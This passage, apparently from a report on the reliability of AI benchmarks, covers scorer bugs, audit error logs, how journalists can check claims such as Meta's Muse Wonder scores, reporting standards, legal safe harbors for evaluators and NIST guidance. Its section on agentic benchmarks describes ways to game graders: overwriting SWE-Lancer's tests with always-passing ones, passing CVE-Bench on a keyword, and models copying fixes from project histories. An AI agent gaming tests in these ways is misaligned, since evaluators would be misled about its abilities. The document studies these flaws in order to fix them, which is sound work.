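where A is the average change in score after an edit that should matter, and F and W are the average changes after edits to format and wording. A high ratio is supposed to be good. In ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognizes hateful text, the repaired program read only the 50 most likely next tokens. The two possible labels were usually not among them, so the program fell back on a default answer. F and W dropped to exactly zero and A was 0.2, so the formula gives 0.2/0.01 = 20. That is higher than the 13.0 that Qwen later scored on TruthfulQA with a working scorer. The team noticed the fault only when it inspected the underlying log-probabilities.

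To guard against such mistakes, Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone treats a result as confirmed:

1. The edits reach the text that the scorer uses, and the program can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model's original score is clearly better than guessing.
3. Edits to format or wording change the score by at least 0.02, so that the ratio does not divide by almost nothing.
4. The margin of error keeps each original item together with its edited versions.
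5. The audit states whether a good model's answers should change after the edit.
6. Every repair to the scorer comes with an inspection of its output and a test that would catch the old bug.

Testing two models on five benchmarks gave ten results to check. Three were ineligible because the edits or the metric did not suit the benchmark, three relied on an unvalidated scorer, and two failed a numerical check. The last two, both on TruthfulQA, passed every check in use but remained "exploratory". No result could reach confirmatory status because the fifth and sixth checks were still only proposals, so the lack of confirmatory results does not show that the five benchmarks are invalid.

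The paper shows that these bugs occur in practice, but not how common they are. It covers one team's software, with 200 items per benchmark, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are practical choices without a statistical basis. Their list includes only faults they encountered themselves.

### What an audit should publish

Li and colleagues want every audit that supports a regulatory decision to include a log of its own errors. Each entry should have eight fields:

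- an identifier and the type of fault
- the date and the check that revealed it
- the models and benchmarks it affected
- the misleading number or pattern that a reader would have seen
- whether the fault was in the original software or came from a repair
- the fix, with a test that fails on the old version
- the result before and after the fix
- whether the fault is now fixed, disclosed but unfixed, or outside the audit's scope

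Such a log helps a reader judge the software, but auditors should also report how they chose the items and how many accepted answers they examined. For each item, they should give the verdict, the reason and any disagreement between reviewers. Others can then recalculate the error rate under a stricter or more lenient standard. Ansari and colleagues have published their data and code.

An audit that reports scores before and after a correction should include a comparison on the same items. The auditor should also disclose who paid, who supplied the materials and whether anyone could veto publication. In November 2024, readers would have learned more about FrontierMath from a dated copy of the contract terms than they did from the later acknowledgment of OpenAI's "support".

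A private benchmark's authors cannot publish full verdicts without revealing the items. They can still report the number of faults of each type and show an outside reviewer a random sample that includes items they consider sound. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI would first need OpenAI's written permission to share the problems OpenAI owns.

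## How a researcher or journalist can check a benchmark claim

A reporter can find out in an hour where a benchmark score came from, but not whether the model had memorized the test. The story's wording should reflect how much the reporter checked.

| Time | Check | Possible finding | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | Trace the claim to its source | The score belongs to a version that most customers cannot use | "A different version achieved the score" |
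| An hour | Look for a result from someone else | Only the developer has reported one | "Self-reported" or "not independently reproduced" |
| A day | Read a random sample of items | Three of 30 answer keys are wrong | "Three of the 30 questions we checked had a wrong answer key" |
| A day | Search for known errors | The benchmark's maker has since corrected many items | "The score comes from a version with known errors" |
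| Weeks | Rerun the test with the same model and settings | The published score lies outside the margin of error | "We could not reproduce the score" |
| Weeks | Test the model on matched new items | It does clearly worse on them | "The score is inflated" |
| Weeks | Commission an expert review | Experts independently agree on the faults | "Experts estimate that 7–14% of the questions are faulty" |

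A score may be "not independently reproduced" because nobody has tried, so the phrase is not evidence that the score is wrong. Calling a score "inflated" means that the model is worse at the kind of question the benchmark tests than its score suggests, and showing this requires a measurement. Neither phrase implies that the developer cheated, an accusation that needs evidence of what the developer knew and did.

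### The first hour, tried on Muse Wonder

A reporter checking a benchmark claim should start by copying it word for word. Meta launched its Muse Wonder models on 12 October 2026. The announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), promises "a frontier model that leads on personal and professional agents" and "state-of-the-art results across key benchmarks". The second claim covers two models, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. To check it, a reporter needs to know which model led, on which benchmarks, and against which other models.

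The next step is to find the results behind the claim. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (박정환, 2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, goes through Meta's results table row by row. Meta compared its two Muse Wonder models with three rivals on 14 measures. Meta's models came first on seven, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first on six.

The reporter then identifies the version, the settings and who ran the test. Muse Wonder Full took most of the first places, but it is available only to subscribers to Meta's coding service, Muse Code, whose plans start at $50 a month. Developers who pay by use get the standard model, which beat all three rivals on four of the 14 measures. Setting the standard model's reasoning effort to "max" does not switch it to Full. Meta's score of 85.6 for long-term memory comes from MemoryBench, an internal test.

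Companies often announce benchmark scores without the settings used to produce them. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that they publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts or sampling. Marie considers it too simple to conclude from the scores published in early September that Meta's earlier Muse Spark 1.3 was better at agentic coding than GPT-6 and far better than Claude Fable 5.1. A reporter who cannot find the settings should ask the company for them.

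Finally, the reporter looks for a result from someone else. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, Meta's table lists a score of 57.5 for Full. The benchmark's official leaderboard lists 53.1%, which is 4.4 points below Meta's figure and 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. The benchmark has only 20 tasks (Desai, 2026, *SWE-Marathon*), so each is worth 5 points and both gaps amount to less than one task. A reporter could write that Full scores slightly lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's table, but not that Meta inflated its result or that Full is better than Sonnet.

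Meta reported a score of 79.0 on DeepSWE. Epoch AI republishes data from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where each configuration runs the full test four times with the same scaffold. A leaderboard entry would be a fair check on Meta's score only if it was for Full at the same reasoning effort.

Meta's table lists a score of 56 for the Full version of Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, two points below Opus 5.5. In November, a reporter would have found a score of 44 for Muse Wonder in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). It would be wrong to report a 12-point drop, because the 44 is for the standard model and comes from a different version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index on 27 October, adding two benchmarks, upgrading three and removing three. Scores from the two versions are not comparable,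 even though Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both. Artificial Analysis' figures do show that the standard model is 14 points behind Opus 5.5 on the new index.

Outside evaluators also change their methods. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so models it tested in January and March had different tools.

After an hour, a reporter could accurately write: "In Meta's own comparison of five models, its new models came first on seven of 14 measures. Most of those results came from a version available only to subscribers."

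In the announcement, Meta plots its models' scores on tasks it targeted in later training against their scores on tasks it did not target. A reporter could ask the company which of the 14 measures belong to each group, since a lead on untargeted tasks is better evidence of general ability.

### A day with the items

If a benchmark's questions are public, an auditor can number them, have a computer choose 30 at random, and publish the random seed so that others can draw the same sample. The auditor, or someone who knows the subject, answers each question before looking at the answer key. A question counts as faulty if the key is wrong, if another answer is equally defensible, or if the question omits information needed to answer it.

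A small sample can reveal faults in a benchmark but cannot rule them out. Suppose an auditor checks 30 items and finds no faults. If 10% of the benchmark's items were faulty, the chance of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a rate much above 10% is unlikely. If 5% were faulty, the chance would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the result is quite consistent with a 5% fault rate, which could change the order of the leading models.

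If an auditor finds no faults in n sampled items, the highest fault rate p that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is approximately 3/n. The table also shows the 95% confidence interval when a tenth of the sampled items are faulty.

| Items read | If none is faulty, the true rate could still be | If a tenth are faulty, the true rate is probably |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2–27% |
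| 60 | 5% | 4–21% |
| 100 | 3% | 5–18% |
| 300 | 1% | 7–14% |

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who notices only half the errors and finds none in 30 questions cannot rule out an error rate of 19%. The story should give the numbers, as in "we found no errors in 30 randomly chosen questions", rather than call the benchmark sound.

The auditor should look for faults that other people have already found, which may be listed in the benchmark's changelog, in bug reports on its code repository, or in papers that cite it. A reporter checking an old FrontierMath score, for example, would learn that Epoch AI later corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025) mentions a finding that about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had wrong or unsupportable answers. Artificial Analysis has since replaced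 that test in its index with a refined set of 1,000 questions.

### Several weeks of testing

A rerun should use the same model version, settings and test items as the developer used. If any of these differ, a lower score may only reflect the different conditions. An agent's results also vary between attempts, so the auditor should run each task several times. If the published score still lies outside the margin of error, the auditor can write that the result did not reproduce. The cause may be an undisclosed setting, a change to the model, or a mistake by the auditor or the developer.

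A successful rerun does not rule out memorization, so the auditor also needs new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. The timed comparison used for GSM1k is a practical way to check that the new questions are not harder. With a small set, an auditor can detect only large drops in score. For a model that scores around 80%, 100 new questions are enough to reliably detect only drops of more than about 8 points, a threshold as large as any drop in the GSM1k study.

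Expert review suits newsrooms that already know doctors, lawyers or engineers willing to help. Two experts should judge each item independently, without knowing which answers the models gave. The items should be a random sample that includes some the models got right.

A newsroom that wants to know whether a model can do the newsroom's work may learn more by testing it on that work. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) recommends "fail tests" built around the tasks and standards an editor cares about. The article describes a workshop where 23 journalists tried to design a common benchmark for news. They identified six uses, including summarization and fact-checking, but newsrooms do these tasks very differently, and sharing real material raises confidentiality problems.

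### Guides for journalists

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* describes a fact-check that takes about three minutes and uses the coalition's database of scores. The reporter opens the model's page to see whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and whether it carries a warning against comparing it with others. The page also shows whether anyone has reported results in the area the claim concerns. A badge such as "14 / 39 reported" means that 14 of the model's 39 scores have settings documented well enough to rerun the test.

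The guide suggests replacing "Model X is the best" with a statement that Model X has the highest self-reported score on a named benchmark and that the database contains no independent results. It also recommends that reporters cite the date of the database version they used.

If a company makes a safety claim and the database has no matching evaluation, a reporter should search the company's technical report and ask its press office before reporting the absence, because the database may be incomplete. The guide's advice to reporters that "the absence is your story" therefore needs caution.

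The summary scores on the site can also mislead. When a model has several results on one benchmark, the site shows their median, as the EvalEval Coalition explains in its quickstart guide. If a developer reports 90% with five attempts per question and an outsider reports 70% with one attempt, the page shows 80%, a score neither of them measured. A more detailed view lists each result with its source and settings.

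Aspen Digital, the technology program of the Aspen Institute, wrote its primer for readers with no technical background. It recommends finding out who made a benchmark and why, and looking at sample questions, because one test with "chemistry" in its name might cover chemical prediction and another laboratory safety. In its dermatology example, many AI models score highly on a widely used collection of skin images. When researchers tested popular models on another set and separated the results by skin tone, the models performed significantly worse on darker skin. A reporter can ask for such a breakdown without running any tests.

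CJR's *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, written by two journalists and a computer scientist, is older and covers AI tools in general. It recommends asking whether a figure such as "95 percent accuracy" comes from realistic cases or only from a held-back part of the original data, and which kind of error matters most. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicted whether defendants would commit another crime. Its accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants, but it wrongly predicted reoffending twice as often for Black defendants as for white defendants.

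### What news organizations have found

Reporters have often exposed misleading performance claims without rerunning the developer's benchmark. After Meta released Llama 4, The Verge asked the company about the special version on Chatbot Arena. Meta said that it experimented with all kinds of versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open model, an answer heise online describes as somewhat evasive.

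LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, responses and votes. The Decoder reports that they showed long, heavily formatted responses with frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the released, downloadable model, which ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. Meta told TechCrunch that it often explores multiple variants. On the first day, reporters could have written that the ranked model was not the released one, because Meta's label called it "Experimental", but they needed the later test to write that the released model did worse.

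In 2016, Epic, a large health technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it without any independent validation. According to CJR, University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021 and found that it worked much worse than advertised. The medical news site STAT followed up with a series of investigations, and a year later Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version. The academics had the patient data needed for a test, which a newsroom would have struggled to get.

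Journalists ran their own tests after OpenAI advertised GPT-5's improved visual reasoning in 2025. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the model when, where and by whom photographs had been taken, and found a slight improvement. Bellingcat, an investigative outlet, tested only whether models could work out where a photograph was taken, and found that GPT-5, even in its "Thinking" and "Pro" modes, did significantly worse than OpenAI's older o4-mini-high. OpenAI's benchmark scores may have been accurate, but the gain did not carry over to every task that a reader might call "visual reasoning". The Columbia Journalism Review's account includes no response from OpenAI.

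### Obstacles to running a test

The cost of running a benchmark varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis spent $6.95 per task on Muse Wonder at its highest effort, and $0.14 on Meta's Muse Ember. At those rates, running 100 similar tasks four times each would cost $2,780 for Muse Wonder and $56 for Muse Ember. Long agent tasks can cost far more. Desai reports an average of 31 million tokens per attempt on SWE-Marathon, so one run of all 20 tasks would use about 620 million tokens.

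A company can also change a hosted model without changing its name. For example, Meta's documentation lists Muse Wonder as a preview, so a test in December may not reach the model that Meta tested in October. The auditor should record the date and exact model identifier, save every response, and repeat a few items at the end to check whether the model's behaviour has changed. If the provider has withdrawn log-probabilities, the auditor must use text-only methods to look for contamination.

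Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer, which may then train on them. The terms can differ even between two services from one company. Meta does not train on prompts sent through its pay-by-use interface, according to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시*, but Muse Code subscriptions start in a "contributor mode" that lets Meta train on customers' code and conversations. Testing Muse Wonder Full requires a subscription, so an auditor should turn this mode off before sending any questions. The auditor should also hold back some of the new questions, so that a later test can use ones that no developer has received.

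A developer's terms of service may forbid the test. In *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, Goldman reports on a paper by 23 researchers, academics and creative workers who found that terms often prohibit research into a model's vulnerabilities. The companies named include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Testing a model on school maths questions is unlikely to cause trouble, but running a safety benchmark may mean sending hundreds of requests for dangerous information. The company could close the tester's account halfway through or take legal action.

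### Legal protection for evaluators

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies voluntarily make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who evaluate its models in good faith and in the public interest, provided they follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would promise not to suspend their accounts for this work. The proposal covers journalists as well as academics.

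Companies have been slow to accept it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work. Developers reasonably worry that someone trying to misuse a model could claim to be testing it. The disclosure condition partly addresses this by giving companies a rule for judging whether a tester acted in good faith.

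In January 2026, HackerOne, a security company that connects businesses with outside testers, published a shared framework for authorizing and legally protecting good-faith tests of AI systems (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). It extends a 2022 framework for ordinary security research, which HackerOne says many organizations have adopted (SecurityBrief UK, *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers*, 2026). The AI framework can help an evaluator only if the company that runs the model agrees to it. A reporter who wants to rerun a benchmark should check that the company's version covers tests of accuracy, not just searches for security flaws.

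US law gives evaluators limited protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office considers some common testing techniques to fall outside this ban, so an evaluator who uses only these may have a defence. But the office did not grant an exemption for AI research, so other techniques may still break the law. Evaluators could also face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. A newsroom that plans to test a model's safeguards should therefore consult a lawyer first.

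### Right of reply and correction

Before publishing, the auditor should send the findings to the developer and the benchmark's maker, since either may be responsible for a fault. The message should include the exact claim, the model identifier, the dates, the settings and a few sample responses to items the auditor is willing to expose. The deadline for a reply should give the developer enough time to check its records or repeat a short test.

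A company's reply can change the result, as happened for three developers in the Stanford survey of train-test overlap. If a company objects that the auditor used the wrong settings, the auditor can ask for the right ones and rerun the affected items. If the company refuses to supply them, the story should report both the objection and the refusal. If the company doesn't reply at all, that is not evidence that the finding is correct.

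Errors may be found after publication. If the auditor's own grader rejected correct answers, the correction should give the old and new scores and explain the cause, and anyone who repeated the original figure should be told. A finding can also become outdated without having been wrong, for example when a benchmark's maker repairs its answer key or a developer replaces the model. A dated note is then enough, and the original result should stay online with the version numbers that applied at the time.

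## Proposed standards for benchmarks and score reports

Less than five months after OpenAI endorsed SWE-Bench Pro, the company's own audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Several groups have proposed standards to catch such faults before people rely on a benchmark. Some, like the Oxford review's eight recommendations, cover how to build a benchmark, while others cover how to report scores, correct mistakes or keep questions secret.

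### Checklists for building benchmarks

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues list 46 good practices for benchmark makers, drawn from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. They scored 24 benchmarks on each practice, giving 15 points for full compliance, 10 for partial compliance, 5 for mentioning the issue without acting on it, and 0 for neither mentioning nor acting on it.

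| Stage | Number of practices | Average score out of 15 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | 10.7 | State human and random performance levels |
| Implementation | 11 | 6.1 | Provide a script that reproduces the published results |
| Documentation | 18 | 10.1 | Discuss the benchmark's limitations |
| Maintenance | 3 | 9.7 | Name a contact person |

Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and 14 had neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty. MMLU scored lowest overall, at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. The announcements of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

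MMLU also has many wrong answer keys, but these did not lower its score, because the reviewers worked from papers, websites and code and did not recheck the answers. Following a good practice also does not always prevent the fault it addresses. GPQA's makers were among the few who had protected their questions with a unique identifier or encryption, but rephrased GPQA questions still entered Soofi S's training data because a hosting website had labelled the test set "train".

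Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for faults in the tasks themselves. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether an agent needs the intended ability to succeed (task validity), whether the grader passes an agent only if it has succeeded (outcome validity), and how the makers report results. They applied it to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The team ran experiments to measure the effects:

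- In tau-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes an agent that changes nothing. An agent that always gives an empty response therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o.
- SWE-Lancer keeps its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite the files without the password. By replacing every test with one that always passes, it could score 100%.
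- KernelBench checks programs for graphics processors on random numbers but never varies the shape of the data. This overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- OSWorld relies on live websites, and changes to them broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. The team estimates that this cost one leading agent 28 points. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the agent would have had to solve every broken task to lose that much.

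The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. For one kind of attack, the grader checked only whether the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass without making the attack work. Repairing this and other faults reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

One checklist item, keeping agents away from the correct solution, would have caught the project histories from which IQuest-Coder and Claude Opus 4.6 copied repairs. The checklist would probably have missed the fault in pylint-4551, where the hidden tests require a function name that the task never mentions. Two relevant items are to have people check the tests and to show that an automatic solver can complete the task, but engineers had already checked Verified's tests, and the original repair passes them. Finding this kind of fault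 requires someone to read the task without knowing the solution.

### Formats for reporting scores

Three formats from 2025 would standardize the information reported about a test or a score. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) propose 27 questions about an evaluation, covering who made it, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. They tried the format on ImageNet, HumanEval and MT-Bench, which uses a language model as the judge.

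*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's evaluation results wherever people can download or use the model. Each card lists the languages and types of input tested, then the benchmark, metric and prompting method for every score. The cards come from a team led by the University of Copenhagen and are separate from the EvalEval Coalition's Evaluation Cards.

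*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, but it covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard's 28 criteria cover details such as the exact model version, the number of items and runs, human performance, and what result would show that the developer's conclusion was wrong. If a detail could help someone misuse a model, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publish that body's confirmation.

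| Format | Who fills it in | A past problem it would have exposed | A past problem it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval Factsheets | The benchmark's maker | The "MATH" score that came from a version with a tenth as many problems | Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena |
| EvalCards | The model's developer | The extra prompting that GPT-4o received and its rivals did not | The 23 problems OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified |
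| STREAM, if extended to other subjects | The model's developer | Meta's use of a different Llama 4 version from the one it released | Errors in the answer key that the developer did not know about |

A card can only include results that someone has measured. To make models comparable, Dhar and colleagues want every developer to report zero-shot scores, which come from prompts without worked examples, but their sample card for OLMo 2, an open model, has no zero-shot score for six of its ten benchmarks.

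In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. All three had helped write the standard, but they sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalizing them. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report included an example question or a description of what evidence would disprove its conclusions. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

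One of their cases shows how much the format of a test can matter for safety. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems, OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. When SecureBio, one of the test's makers, required them to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden this 9-point gain in a potentially dangerous ability. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended version only later, so better reporting alone might not have revealed the gain at the time.

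### Corrections, audit trails and retirement

In *BetterBench*, Reuel and colleagues advise benchmark makers to mark small corrections with a version number and publish larger changes as a new version. When makers retire a benchmark, they should label it as retired and keep its data, code and documentation available. The SWE-bench website does not label Verified as retired and still presents it as reliable.

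Epoch AI followed part of this advice when it numbered the second version of FrontierMath, but it did not identify the problems it had corrected. A public error log would list each faulty item with the fault, the date and the repair, much like the log that Li and colleagues propose for an auditor's own software. For a private test, the log could give each item's number and type of fault without printing the item.

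In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score should come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's maker did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer should report a separate score for that part.

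SWE-Bench Pro shows how useful that second score would be. A model that scores 80.3% could have passed anywhere from 56 to all 200 of the public tasks that OpenAI's agent-assisted review judged broken. Its score on the other 531 tasks could therefore be anywhere from 73% to 100%. OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks, which would be needed to narrow that range.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement included no results for other companies' models and no explanation of what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

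If a benchmark maker publishes an audit trail that lists every hidden requirement, later models can learn them, and their scores on those tasks will mean less. Rewriting the tasks to state these requirements would avoid this.

Benchmark makers also need a rule for when to stop using a test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding in advance to revise, expand or retire a benchmark once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. A plateau can also be a sign of faulty items, as it was on SWE-bench Verified, so a benchmark should be audited before it is retired.

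### Secret and renewed questions

Keeping questions private makes them less likely to enter training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors. Anyone can check MMLU's answer about imports and GDP against an economics textbook. Errors in FrontierMath's private problems remained for about a year and a half, until Epoch AI's own review found them. OpenAI and Datacurve found faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, but outsiders cannot check whether the 858 tasks that Scale AI holds back are any better.

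*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) adds that the owner of a private test alone decides who can take it, which questions it contains and how to score them. Other benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveBench, for example, adds new questions every month and publishes old ones, so outsiders can eventually check them. But scores from different months are then harder to compare, because one set of questions may be easier than another.

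Wohnig and colleagues propose a supervised exam for AI models, similar to the SAT for American students. Their prototype, PeerBench, would work in rounds of about a month:

1. Approved examiners, who put down a deposit, write questions and scoring rules and keep them secret.
2. They publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, so that nobody can change them unnoticed.
3. They test models released before anyone wrote the questions, and publish fingerprints of the responses.
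4. A public source of random numbers selects some questions for release, and other examiners check these and rerun them.
5. At the end of the round, the examiners publish all the questions and responses and never use the questions again.

Examiners who cheat can lose their deposit, and those who write poor questions have less influence on the final scores.

The random release would catch most large-scale cheating early. Suppose an examiner falsifies the results on 10 of 100 questions, and the system releases 20. The other examiners would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one falsified result. They might still miss a small change, because a model's responses can differ between runs.

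Fingerprints do not prevent an examiner from secretly giving the questions to a developer. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on honest examiners, although large disagreements between examiners' scores could reveal a leak. The prototype also sends questions to models on the developers' own servers, so a company could answer with a different model from the one it sells. The paper also recommends running every model in a sealed environment, which would prevent this.

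Wohnig and colleagues want to keep public benchmarks for practice and use the exam only for certified scores. They suggest that an organization such as NIST could host it, with small fees and public money to cover the cost. They have not yet worked out a scoring system that resists collusion between examiners.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks to find out why some stop distinguishing between the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that any model has reached. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

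S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores. S is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

That count depends heavily on how the team calculated SE. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top score on a 10,000-question test is 92% and the fifth is 88%. Treating the test as 100 questions gives SE = √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12)/100), or 4.2 points, and S = 0.41, which the team classes as moderate saturation. With all 10,000 questions, SE is 0.42 points and S is practically zero. When the team recalculated the index using full question counts, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed similar (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% remained in the same category.

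Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. The result for size is partly built into the formula, since more questions reduce SE and therefore S. Private benchmarks were not reliably less saturated than public ones, but the sample included 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to rule out a real difference. The study also measured each benchmark's saturation at only one point in time, so it does not show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

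The result is even weaker evidence about contamination, which the index does not measure. Keeping a test private can protect it from memorization without keeping it difficult. If five models have never seen a private test and all score between 89% and 91%, the test is saturated but not contaminated. A public test can be contaminated and still separate the models, as when one model has memorized it and scores 95% while the others score 75%.

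### What public bodies ask for

Most official guidance on benchmarks is advisory. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and took comments until 31 March. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presents researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents.

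The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed its first best-practice guidance in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. For problems specific to testing agents, such as scaffold choice, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft. It would therefore not have prevented the faults in SWE-bench Verified or the misleading comparisons in launch announcements.

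ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft of a four-stage method for organizations to build assessments around their own goals instead of using a standard test. In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on it from both evaluators and users of evaluation reports. In November, it requested comments on another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on studies that measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. STREAM does not cover uplift studies, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon.

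NIST also tests models itself, through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the program uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers can have their models tested on this data in a secure environment, which reduces the risk of contamination. The program starts with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). It is close to the supervised exam that Wohnig and colleagues propose, but it does not yet cover the coding and reasoning scores that companies advertise most.

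Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as a key part of the code.

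### Objections and adoption

Standards can burden small groups. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that involving subject experts is harder for researchers with less money and fewer connections, so a strict standard could reduce the variety of people who make benchmarks. But many of their other recommendations, such as naming a contact person, take little time. Dhar and colleagues designed their cards to include only tests that a developer has already run. They also argue that a company able to train a model with billions of parameters can afford a standard set of tests, but that argument doesn't apply to a university group that makes benchmarks.

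Makers and developers may also treat a checklist as a box-ticking exercise. *BetterBench* gives all its criteria equal weight, and only three of them cover maintenance. A maker who adds a contact name can raise the benchmark's maintenance score by 5 points out of 15, while correcting 100 wrong answers may not raise any score. Reuel and colleagues reply that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a company satisfies a rule by disclosing incomplete or flattering results. Independent checks on a random sample of items would make this harder.

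Companies that help to write standards may favour themselves. All five people who wrote *Eval Factsheets* work at Meta, whose models compete on many of the benchmarks the format could describe. It has no pass mark, which limits the opportunity for bias, but its designers chose which questions are mandatory. STREAM's developers consulted AI companies but come from research and policy organizations. One of these is SecureBio, whose virology test appears in all three reports that Reed and colleagues graded.

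Tests can also become outdated before anyone agrees on a standard. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index less than three months after NIST stopped taking comments on AI 800-2, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark a month later. Standards for version numbers, error logs and test settings should last longer because they do not depend on a particular benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" and plan to update it.

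There are some signs of adoption, such as the numbered revisions of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Reed and colleagues graded reports that predate STREAM, so their grades don't measure whether companies follow it. Reporting in general remains incomplete, as most results in the EvalEval Coalition's database still lack at least one test setting.
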